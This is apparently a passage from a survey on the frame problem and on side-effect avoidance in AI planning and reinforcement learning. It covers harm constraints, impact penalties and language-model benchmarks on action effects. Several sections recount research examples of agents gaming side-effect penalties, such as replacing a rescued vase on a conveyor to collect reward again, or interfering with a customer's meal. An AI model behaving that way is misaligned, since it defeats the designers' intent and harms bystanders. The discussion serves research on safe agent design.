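Miracchi doubts that any formal processing could amount to using relevance as people do. Miracchi's example is the rule that a guest invited to dinner by a colleague doesn't arrive empty-handed. The invitation may come by email, by post or in conversation, and in any wording. The guest may bring wine, flowers, a dessert or a toy for the colleague's child. These cases have their meaning in common, but a computer can respond only to their form. Miracchi therefore expects formal systems to reproduce intelligent behaviour only in specialised and restricted circumstances. This is why Miracchi's updated frame problem covers the body and the environment as well as computation.

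A current language model can recognise the invitation in any of these forms and suggest any of these gifts, using only arithmetic. So the expected restriction has not held for tasks like this one. Whether the model genuinely uses meaning is a separate question, and better gift suggestions won't settle it for someone who thinks that genuine use requires a mind.

Chow (2013) argues that the frame problem is best understood as a set of closely related problems, and describes six of them. At least two need different answers here. One is whether a computer can use relevant knowledge across open-ended subjects without examining everything it has. Language models sometimes fail at this, as people do, but they succeed often enough to refute the claim that computation can't do it.

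A second question is how trained networks pick out what is relevant. The attention formula specifies how the network calculates the weights, but not why a particular set of trained numbers gives the wire a high weight and the wallpaper a low one. The available explanation is historical, like Sperber and Wilson's for people: training kept the numbers that had worked on earlier text. This explains why the network succeeds on cases like those in its training data, but is much less useful for predicting where it will fail. The author of a rule-based program can read through its rules and find that none of them mentions vases, whereas the owner of a robot that runs on a trained network has no such list and has to test whether the robot will notice the vase.

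## Effects the planner can foresee but the goal does not mention

A robot that correctly predicts it will break a vase may still drive into it, because plans that break the vase and plans that avoid it both pass the goal test. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes two such failures. A construction robot, told to fill a pothole, repairs the road but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and spilled oil in the path of traffic. A software agent, told to bring a disk below 90 percent full, deletes irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. Even if the machines' action descriptions include the tar and the lost files, neither goal rules out these effects.

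"The First Law of Robotics" is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which overrides its duty to obey. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version that a planner could apply in a reasonable time. They considered giving every state a score, but a planner looking for the highest score may have to examine every plan. Requiring the planner to prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless would also take too long. They instead let the user state constraints alongside the goal and had the planner accept any plan that satisfied both.

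### What must not change and what must be put back

Let $W_0$ be the planner's description of the starting state, and $W_j$ its description after the $j$th of $n$ actions. $C$ is a condition that may contain variables, and $C\theta$ is the same condition with particular objects in place of the variables. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every choice of objects $\theta$,

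$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the description implies the condition. So no action may make an instance of $C$ false if it was true at the start. The constraint doesn't protect instances that were already false. For example, if $C$ is that Gore's files are closed to other readers, the agent must not open any closed file, but it doesn't have to close one that was already open. A user's constraints can't contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

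`dont-disturb` overrides the goal. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files that have no backup, it should refuse the request.

For many purposes this is too strict. A robot that may never have a steamroller on the road can't fill the pothole. Weld and Etzioni's other constraint, `restore(C)`, applies only to the final state $W_n$:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta.$$

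Any instance of $C$ that was true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal $G$ requires it to be false. If $C$ is the condition that an object is off the road, the robot has to take away the steamroller and the spare tar, but it can leave tar in the hole if the goal puts it there. The goal has priority here because Weld and Etzioni thought direct orders should override an agent's tidiness.

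### Deleting a file safely

In their main example, the user imposes this constraint on the software agent:

$$\texttt{dont-disturb}(\mathit{written.to.tape}(f) \vee \mathit{isa}(f,\mathit{file}))$$

Anything that was a file at the start must still be a file or be on tape. The agent considers deleting `paper.tex`, and the listed effect of this action is that `paper.tex` is no longer a file. Before adding the action to its plan, the planner compares the effect with the constraint and works out when the two conflict, which is when `paper.tex` isn't on tape. It then has four possible repairs:

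| Repair | What the planner does | Result for `paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the action if its effect was already true at the start | Not available, because the file existed at the start |
| Confront | If the effect occurs only under some condition, makes sure the condition is false | Not available, because deleting always removes the file |
| Evade | Makes sure the constraint will still be true after the action | Copies the file to tape first |
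| Refuse | Rejects the action and looks for another | Looks for another way to free space |

The repairs that are unavailable here work in other cases. If the agent created a scratch file itself, deleting it only restores the starting condition, so the planner can disavow the conflict. A command that empties a folder deletes `paper.tex` only if the file is in that folder, so the planner can confront the threat by moving the file out first.

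Once a constraint is in a standard form, checking an action against it takes time proportional to $ec$, where $e$ is the number of effects in the action's description and $c$ is the number of basic statements in the constraint. If each action has three effects and the user has imposed ten constraints of two statements each, adding an action to the plan takes only about 60 comparisons, however many other facts the model contains. Dennett's R1D1 ran out of time because it deduced consequences without limit, whereas this planner examines only listed effects. The repairs take longer, and the total time is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to search, but it may force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever.

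For `restore`, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds cleanup goals for whatever the plan disturbed. To print a compressed file, for example, it plans to uncompress the file, print it and compress it again. Cleanup actions can also disturb things, as when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner checks them too. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it skips it and tries the next.

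This method can miss a tidy plan. If either of two actions would achieve the goal and the planner picks the one that makes a permanent mess, it won't go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni did not see this problem in the cases they studied, which they attribute partly to the fact that many actions in kitchens and on computers can be reversed.

### What the user still has to think of

Weld and Etzioni kept classical planning's usual assumptions of complete information and a world that only the agent changes. They also excluded general laws from the model, such as the law that a cup moves with the box it is on. So each action description has to list every change the action causes, which they called "unpalatable" but standard.

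Banning general laws leaves the ramification problem to whoever writes the action descriptions. If the description of pushing a box doesn't mention cups, the planner will approve the push even under a constraint to keep the cup unbroken. Constraints can therefore prevent only damage that the planner predicts.

The user also has to know what to protect. A constraint with a variable improves on adding facts to the goal one by one, because a single line covers every file on the disk, including files the user has forgotten. But it protects only the properties it specifies. An agent that emptied `paper.tex` would free almost as much space as by deleting it, and `paper.tex` would still be a file. The user would have to think of protecting the contents as well.

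Weld and Etzioni listed further gaps. Achieving some goals uses up resources, and they suggested a constraint that would make an agent use as little of a resource as possible. But the planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. They also considered agents that stop people from harming themselves, as a computer does in a small way when it asks whether someone really wants to delete all their files. An agent that doesn't know what other people are trying to do might tidy away their work while they are still using it. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers and never do its job.

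They asked whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm, and whether an agent could trade off one harm against another without heavy computation. They thought the most important question was how to drop the assumptions that the world is static and that the agent has complete information.

Later planning research made one part of the proposal more efficient. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies plans during which a given condition must never become true. Someone still has to supply the condition, but the planner learns during the search which states lead unavoidably to it and can abandon those states early.

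### Penalising change in general

In the 2010s, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, tried to limit side effects without listing them all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room that knocks over a vase of water on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often already arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

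A footnote in the paper says this "seems related to the frame problem". Both problems involve a list that is too long to write, of everything an action leaves unchanged in the frame problem and of everything an agent ought to leave unchanged here. The law of inertia solves the frame problem by replacing the list with a default that is true of most facts and most actions, but this solution doesn't work for goals. The corresponding default, that nothing else should change, would forbid a delivery robot from leaving its starting point. A designer can only ask for as little other change as possible, and then has to decide how to measure change.

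Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the reward for one step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $d$ measures how far that state differs from a *baseline* state $s'_{t+1}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference is penalized. With a suitable $\beta$, an agent will go around a vase to avoid the penalty but will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs.

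Each obvious baseline has a flaw:

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It prevents changes that others make |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | It neglects damage that happens later |

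The starting-state baseline fails in a simulated restaurant where a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. If the customer eats the sushi, the starting state becomes unreachable, so the agent can have a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

The inaction baseline avoids interference, since the customer would also have eaten the sushi without the agent. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent therefore scores highest by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt.

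Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for each change only once, so it has no reason to put the vase back. But if it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling when the next comparison begins, so its breaking seems bound to happen anyway. To detect such delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compared predictions of what would happen afterwards with and without the latest action.

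Choosing $d$ is also difficult. One simple measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. After breaking one vase it can't, so breaking another 99 adds no penalty. *Relative reachability* instead averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach. Each additional broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows.

All these measures depend on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as constant or as constantly changing.

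### Keeping other tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it. So the agent gets an extra, or auxiliary, reward for keeping possible future tasks within reach:

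$$r_{\mathrm{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state, and $F(i)$ is its probability. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the task would take from $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1, so quick tasks count for more and impossible ones count for nothing. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then. (This version of $V_i$ is for worlds without chance events.)

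Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel for a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. It can drive through a vase and arrive in three steps, breaking the vase on the second, or go around the vase and arrive in five. For simplicity, assume there are only two possible future tasks, having the vase whole and having it in pieces, and that they are equally likely. The robot can always break the vase in one step but can never mend it.

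While the vase is whole, the average value of the future tasks is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.9) = 0.95$. Once it is in pieces, the average is $\frac{1}{2}(0 + 1) = 0.5$. Adding up the discounted rewards gives:

| Route | Reward for the delivery | Auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | $0.9^3 = 0.729$ | $0.5855\beta$ |
| Around the vase | $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$ | $0.95\beta$ |

The longer route is better whenever $\beta$ is greater than 0.38. Nobody had to tell the robot that vases matter.

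The formula counts a whole vase and a broken one equally as future goals, and it protects the vase only because breaking it is permanent. This makes it a poor measure of harm. In a model made up of yes-or-no facts that the robot can otherwise change freely, permanently fixing any one of them puts half of all states out of reach, whether the fact is that a light bulb works or that a person is alive. The formula would penalize a driver very little for splashing a pedestrian, who will eventually dry off.

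The reward encourages interference. Suppose uneaten sushi takes the place of the whole vase, eaten sushi takes the place of the broken one, and a customer will eat the sushi on the first step unless the robot takes it away. With the same numbers as before, the robot receives $0.545\beta$ in auxiliary reward for leaving the customer alone and $0.95\beta$ for taking the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues find that, in general, the robot gains by interfering unless the future tasks strongly favour the outcome that would have happened anyway.

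Their remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The first agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it:

$$V_i(s,s') = \gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}$$

In the restaurant, the second agent has let the customer eat, so it can never reach the state with uneaten sushi, and the task of reaching that state now earns nothing whatever the first agent does. Leaving the customer alone is still worth $0.545\beta$, but taking the sushi is worth only $0.5\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues proved that with this change, and without chance events, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the default one.

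Chance events complicate this. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should leave the visitor alone when that is going to happen and avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine times. To do so, it would have to compare its effects with what this particular visitor was going to do. Krakovna and colleagues could not say how to make this comparison outside a simulation.

Krakovna and colleagues also changed their minds about the baseline. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. If the baseline is instead that the agent never acted, the vase would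 stay intact by default, so the agent does have a reason to close the door. The drawback is that an agent may again put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. They suggest preventing this by rewarding every state in which the vase is safe, and not just the act of lifting it off.

Researchers tested the future-task method on small grids. In one, an agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner, where the box gets stuck. Neither push lets the agent return to the exact starting state, so an agent rewarded for reversibility pushed the box into the corner. The future-task agent pushed it aside. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An approximation using a small neural network averaged 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the future-task reward.

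### Planning around other people's goals

An agent that protects only its own options can still limit other people's. A tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can reach it later, but shorter people can't. Klassen and colleagues therefore wrote planners that count how many goals become impossible for others.

Their test with the leaking truck includes a beaver that may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon that may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Neither animal can cross oil, and the truck can clean up to three patches. The direct route to the factory blocks all three goals, and so does the plan with the fewest changes, because it counts every patch of oil equally. A planner that minimizes blocked goals cleans the patches that matter to the animals and blocks only one goal.

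To count changes, the program turns the problem into an ordinary planning task with costs. After the truck reaches the factory, the plan must include an action for each fluent that isn't in the goal. This action costs 0 if the fluent is as it was at the start and 1 if it isn't, so the lowest-cost complete plan has the fewest side effects. To count blocked goals, the program saves a copy of the final state, lets each animal try to reach each of its goals, and restores the saved state after every attempt.

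Minimizing side effects slows planning. In the truck example, ordinary planning took half a second, while minimizing blocked goals took more than 38 seconds. Irrelevant objects also slow the program down. In a warehouse problem, minimizing changes took about 8 seconds, but it took 54 seconds with a duplicate of every object and 213 seconds with two duplicates of each.

The program also needs a list of goals the animals might have. This may be easier to write than a list of everything the truck could damage, and Klassen and colleagues suggest that programs might learn such goals from data. But the planner does not protect goals missing from the list, and it may even disturb more of the surroundings to keep the listed goals possible. It also assumes that the animals wait until the truck has finished. *Epistemic Side Effects*, by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, extends the idea from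 physical effects to changes in what other agents know or believe.

Learned models could help with the vocabulary. In their position paper on such models, Klassen and colleagues point out that a large model learned from data may include facts about vases that no designer would have typed in for a delivery task. A planner could then notice changes its user had not thought of. They also suggest monitoring side effects while the agent carries out the plan. Shakey's monitor did this only when the plan was at risk.

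### Asking the user, and how much delay to accept

Another approach, described by Saisubramanian and colleagues, is for the agent to ask a person which features of its surroundings it may change. The agent first looks for a plan that leaves every doubtful feature alone, and asks only if there isn't one. This works when few features are in doubt, but people tire of answering questions.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a method that puts the task first and limits how much worse the agent may do it to avoid harm. If the quickest drive takes 20 minutes and the limit is 10 percent, the car can spend up to two extra minutes avoiding puddles. If every route within 22 minutes goes through a puddle, the car will splash someone. The method reverses the priority of `dont-disturb`, and they consider it unsuitable where safety is at stake.

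### Effects left out to save time

A designer may know about a side effect and still remove it from the model. Planning with uncertain outcomes is slow, so some planners keep only the most likely outcome of each action. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a pavement beside a street. At high speed, the robot has a 10 percent chance of sliding into the street. If the planner ignores this possibility, its plan doesn't cover what to do there, so the robot has to stop in traffic and make a new plan.

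Their solution uses the full model only where the risk is high enough. The user specifies which features make a state risky, such as being in the street. The program then takes short random walks through the model to estimate each state's chance of leading to a risky one. It includes every outcome where that chance is at least 25 percent, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere.

In tests on charging electric cars, planners that always used the most likely outcome reached risky states without a plan an average of 12 to 20 times, depending on how the researchers set the rewards. The mixed model never did, and it still cut planning time by 21 to 46 percent. On one racetrack, however, it reached such states 17 times, compared with about 12 for a simpler method that always kept two outcomes.

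### Penalties for agents that use language models

Most of these methods need a complete description of the state, which limited them mainly to small grids. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives this as a reason they can't yet be used to regulate advanced agents in open-ended environments. Research on the penalties has continued. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for instance, uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse.

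Newer work on language-model agents returns to several of Weld and Etzioni's ideas. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites an argument that a tool's interface should describe the tool's effects, much as an action description lists what the action changes. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asks people to judge how well an agent repairs damage, including whether the repair does new harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions.

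*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) directly tests a penalty for side effects. Agents could do favours for one another, but some requests were traps that could harm an absent team. With the penalty, the share of trap favours that hurt the absent team fell from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. In another test, the agents received automatic reports of errors that their changes had caused elsewhere. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to carry them out. If so, some of the harm occurred because the agents didn't foresee it, which a penalty alone can't correct.

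## How well language models predict the effects of actions

A language model learns about cups and trays by predicting text. During training it receives a passage such as "she carried the tray into the garden, sat down and picked up her" and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the next word is "cup", the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make "cup" slightly more probable in that context. People in the training text often carry things on trays, plates and carts and then use them somewhere else, and the things almost always arrive with whatever carried them. A network that predicts these passages well behaves as if it followed the rule that objects move with whatever they stand on, although nobody wrote the rule down and no single weight contains it. The network also learns what actions leave unchanged, since people in stories who look up a telephone number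 still have a telephone afterwards.

Researchers usually test what a language model has learned about actions by asking it about many of them. If a question states every effect and law, it tests whether the model can work out what follows, so the model's mistakes are effects it failed to derive. A question tests for unlisted effects only if it leaves out something the model must supply, and most published tests state the effects.

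### Indirect effects in ActionReasoningBench

Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, took eight domains from the International Planning Competition, such as stacking blocks and delivering crates, and translated them into English. A question describes a starting state and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions, and asks about the result. The test has 3,498 questions, of which 2,195 are true-or-false and 1,303 require a written answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the models in each category, and GPT-4o's accuracy on written answers, all in percent:

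| Category | What the model has to work out | Average | GPT-4o, 1 action | GPT-4o, 19 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent tracking | What is now true of one object | 73.6 | 88.5 | 67.4 |
| State tracking | Everything that is now true | 65.6 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Action executability | Which actions are possible, or which step fails | 58.7 | 27.1 | 41.7 |
| Effects of actions | What one further action changes | 62.4 | 82.5 | 76.6 |
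| Numerical | How many facts or actions fit a description | 33.2 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Composite | Combinations of the above | 51.2 | 64.5 | 60.3 |

As the sequences grew longer, the models' accuracy held steady on facts that actions change directly but fell on facts that no action can change, such as which locations have a path between them. A STRIPS planner can't lose these unchangeable facts.

For some questions, Handa and colleagues replaced part of the action descriptions with general laws, so that the model had to derive the ramifications, or indirect effects. For example, a block is clear if nothing is on it, and it is stable if it is clear and on the table. When a robot lifts block A off block B, which is on the table, B becomes clear and therefore stable, but the description of lifting includes neither change. Some facts in the benchmark depend on others through four such levels.

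GPT-4o got none of the written answers to these questions right. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, got 18.4 percent right, which the reported standard errors imply was seven out of 38. Both models did better on true-or-false questions. After one, 10 and 19 actions, GPT-4o scored 81, 57 and 57 percent, and o1-preview scored 86, 79 and 71 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with so few questions GPT-4o's 57 percent could be luck. Still, the models could often recognise an indirect effect that the question named, yet leave it out when they had to list the effects themselves, much as Dennett's R1 overlooked that the bomb would move with the wagon.

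GPT-4o often didn't mention the added facts, although the prompt defined them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it left them out because it had memorised the original domains, which are public and don't contain these facts.

Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The benchmark also contains errors, which Wu and Liu (2025) found while testing their own method, *ProRAC*. For example, the benchmark labels one plan as possible even though it has a hoist put down a crate that it isn't holding. Wu and Liu corrected the wrong labels they found but suspect a systematic problem, so the percentages are only approximate.

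### Rewriting the whole state after each action

ProRAC makes a language model work through a sequence of actions as a planner would:

1. The model extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, a separate call gives the model the current state, that one action and a description of the domain. The model checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object.
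3. The model compares the final state with the question.

A STRIPS planner would change only the facts listed in an action's effects, but here the model rewrites every fact after each action, so it can get a fact wrong even if the action doesn't affect it. With 30 facts and 19 actions, it writes 570 facts. If it has a one in a thousand chance of getting each fact wrong, the chance that it makes no mistakes is $0.999^{570}$, or about 57 percent.

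Wu and Liu compared ProRAC with simply giving the model the problem. In most cases it helped GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, sometimes dramatically, but there were exceptions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini often did worse with it. These are some of the largest changes in both directions, in percent:

| Model | Task and domain | Direct prompt | ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Effects, Mystery (transport with limited fuel) | 45.5 | 91.3 |
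| DeepSeek-V3 | Effects, Mystery | 52.2 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Executability, Satellite | 56.8 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | State tracking, Visitall (moving around a grid) | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Effects, Grippers | 84.6 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Checking plans, Floortile | 100 | 60.0 |

Wu and Liu attribute the loss in Visitall to its starting states, which list every connection between locations and so give the model a lot to extract and carry forward. Some of the gains may also come from the examples in ProRAC's prompts, since DeepSeek-V3 reached 91.3 percent on effects in Mystery with only two worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

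Wu and Liu sorted the typical errors of all the methods under the three classical problems:

- **Frame:** After an action, the model changes the recorded state of an unrelated object, or fails to change that of an object the action affected. If one truck drove to a depot and the model recorded that a different truck had moved too, that would be a frame error.
- **Ramification:** Someone takes a block off another block and puts it on the table. The model records that the moved block is clear but not that the block underneath has become clear.
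- **Qualification:** The model adds a precondition that isn't in the description and rejects an action that is possible. GPT-4o-mini did this most often.

These errors only loosely resemble the original frame problem, which was about writing descriptions. Here the model has a usable description and doesn't follow it. The models also predict obstacles that don't exist, whereas classical programs overlooked real ones, such as the potato in the tailpipe. The errors still fit the definition of an underived effect, because the correct answer follows from the prompt.

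ProRAC also depends on how well someone has written the effects of each action. In its description of the crate-delivery domain, the only effect of driving a truck is to change the truck's location. This works because the state records a loaded crate as being in the truck and gives it no separate location. If it did, the state would still list the crate at the old location after the truck moved, as with the cup on Shakey's box.

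### Long plans with listed effects

Newer models can keep track of listed effects through very long plans. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks in eight competition domains. They gave each model a formal description of the task, with every precondition and effect, and no tools. A separate program checked each plan, so a model that lost track of a fact the plan needed would usually fail.

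Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved 245 of the tasks. The best classical planner in the comparison, which had won a track of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Some valid plans had several hundred steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. The classical planners used far less computing power and typically took seconds on a single processor core.

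Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings, so that a truck was no longer recognisable as one. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, although GPT-5 fell to 152. In four of the domains, Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often identified the familiar puzzle behind the strings. In the other four it never did, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names. This suggests that a model can follow listed effects without relying much on what it knows about the objects involved.

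PlanBench, an older benchmark, is much easier, with at most five blocks and 16 steps in its block-stacking tasks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved between 97 and 99 percent of the problems in four PlanBench sets without help, while GPT-5.4 solved only 7 to 49 percent. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged about 77 percent on the same sets, so GPT-5.4's low scores may reflect how the researchers ran it more than what it can do.

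These results make it likely that current models would score far above 18.4 percent on ActionReasoningBench's questions about indirect effects. The evidence is not conclusive, because standard planning tasks list each action's effects directly and give a model few general laws to apply. These tasks also don't test whether a model can predict unlisted effects, since a plan counts as valid if it works according to the task's description.

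### Effects that the question leaves out

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing for unlisted effects. The benchmark has 130 questions for each of eight tasks that a planner performs. In one task, called progression, the model has to list every fact that an action makes true and every fact it makes false. An answer that omits a fact or includes a wrong one scores zero.

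One question is about loading package p3 into a truck. The English version describes the cities, trucks and packages but doesn't state what loading changes, so the model must supply the effects. DeepSeek-V3 answered 76 percent of the progression questions correctly with only the English text, and 87 percent with the formal description, which lists the effects. In these domains, then, it could supply most of the unlisted effects.

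Some of the model's mistakes may come from not knowing the domain author's conventions, even if it knows how packages behave. The usual formal version of this domain treats a package in a truck as no longer at the truck's location, but anyone looking at the real truck would say the package is still there. Full marks also wouldn't show that a model had foreseen a scratched floor, because the benchmark doesn't represent scratches.

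o1-preview had the best progression score, 89 percent. It missed some effects, such as a rover's camera becoming uncalibrated after taking a picture, and predicted others that do not occur, such as the rover's store emptying when it sends rock data to the lander. It scored only 44 percent on listing all the actions possible in a state. Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, which probably lowered the scores of those that reason at length.

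Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same benchmark to small and medium-sized open models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted two separate abilities better than one. One is working out which actions are possible and what they change. The other is working out what can ever be reached from a state, and what every route to the goal must pass through. In their statistical model, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

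$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \cdot \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's two abilities, $b$ for the question's difficulty on each, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.95 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.19, and perfecting the first ability raises it only to 0.2.

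Larger models and longer reasoning improved predictions of immediate effects but barely changed the ability to judge which states can be reached. Letting the models keep notes in files, with lists of visited states and dead ends, didn't improve overall accuracy for seven of eight models. This weakness matters for irreversible side effects, because a model that predicts a vase will break must also judge whether any later action can make it whole again. None of these models had more than 27 billion parameters, so the strongest models may not share the weakness.

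Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a candidate answer was valid. It was right 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for the models' own verdicts on the same answers. The models therefore contained some information needed for a correct verdict that didn't reach the output.

### Ten facts on the way to the library

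*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests language models on the philosophers' version of the frame problem. The model plays a city guide whose client wants to go to the library. The prompt lists ten facts about the city, including an old café, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays and mimosa in bloom. The model has to separate the facts that affect the route from those it can ignore, and suggest a route. The prompt adds that the path near the café is closed and that the client wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the train delays, which would hardly matter for a walk to the library, become relevant.

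Oka ran 13 model configurations five times each. ChatGPT-4o scored every answer on six criteria worth ten points each, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the new facts. The average scores out of 60 were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
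| Seven other small open configurations | 0 to 19 |

ChatGPT-4o graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. Oka numbered the answers to hide which model had written them, but ChatGPT-4o might still have favoured answers that resembled its own. The wide gap between the large commercial models and the smallest open ones is probably real, since some of the small models gave no usable answer. A difference of a few points between two commercial models is much less reliable.

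A larger problem is that the prompt supplies the ten facts. Someone had already done the hard part of the relevance problem by searching everything known about the city and picking out a short list. The model even learns from the prompt that some of the facts don't matter. Dennett's R2D1 could have labelled ten implications before the bomb went off. R1 would have been in the same position only if its designers had given it a list of ten facts, including "there is a bomb on the wagon", and asked which of them affected its plan.

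A good answer requires some knowledge that isn't in the prompt, such as that people shouldn't walk past a building that is about to collapse. So Oka's test supports the earlier argument that trained networks can identify relevant facts without rules for relevance, but it supports this only for facts in the prompt.

### Language models as authors of planning descriptions

A programmer can have a language model write the formal description of a planning problem and leave the search for a plan to a classical planner. La Malfa and colleagues built a system that does both steps without human help. A language model translates an English request into PDDL files, a planner searches for a plan, and the model is called again to repair the files using the error messages. With GPT-5.4 writing the files, success on the four PlanBench sets rose to between 90 and 100 percent.

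Translating a goal into a planning language is easier for language models than predicting the effects of actions. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 percent correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash translated 96 percent correctly. But even a correct translation of "the parcel is in the hall" doesn't require the planner to keep a vase intact while moving the parcel.

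The model also has to write down what each action changes, and it can use background knowledge to fill gaps. *SPAR* (2025) describes a system for flying robots in which the model writes a full planning domain from a user's description that may omit some preconditions and effects. In *PSALM-V* (2025), the model predicts the preconditions and effects, then receives a further prompt with the results of running a plan in the environment and an instruction to "infer missing or correct wrong" ones. That prompt also lists the predicates to use. If none of them describes scratches, the model can't add a scratch as an effect, even if it can predict that grit will cause one.

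Several systems check the finished domain description by trying to plan with it. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) treats an unreachable goal as one type of error and fixes it by adding the missing predicates or effects. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses example problems with their plans and landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point.

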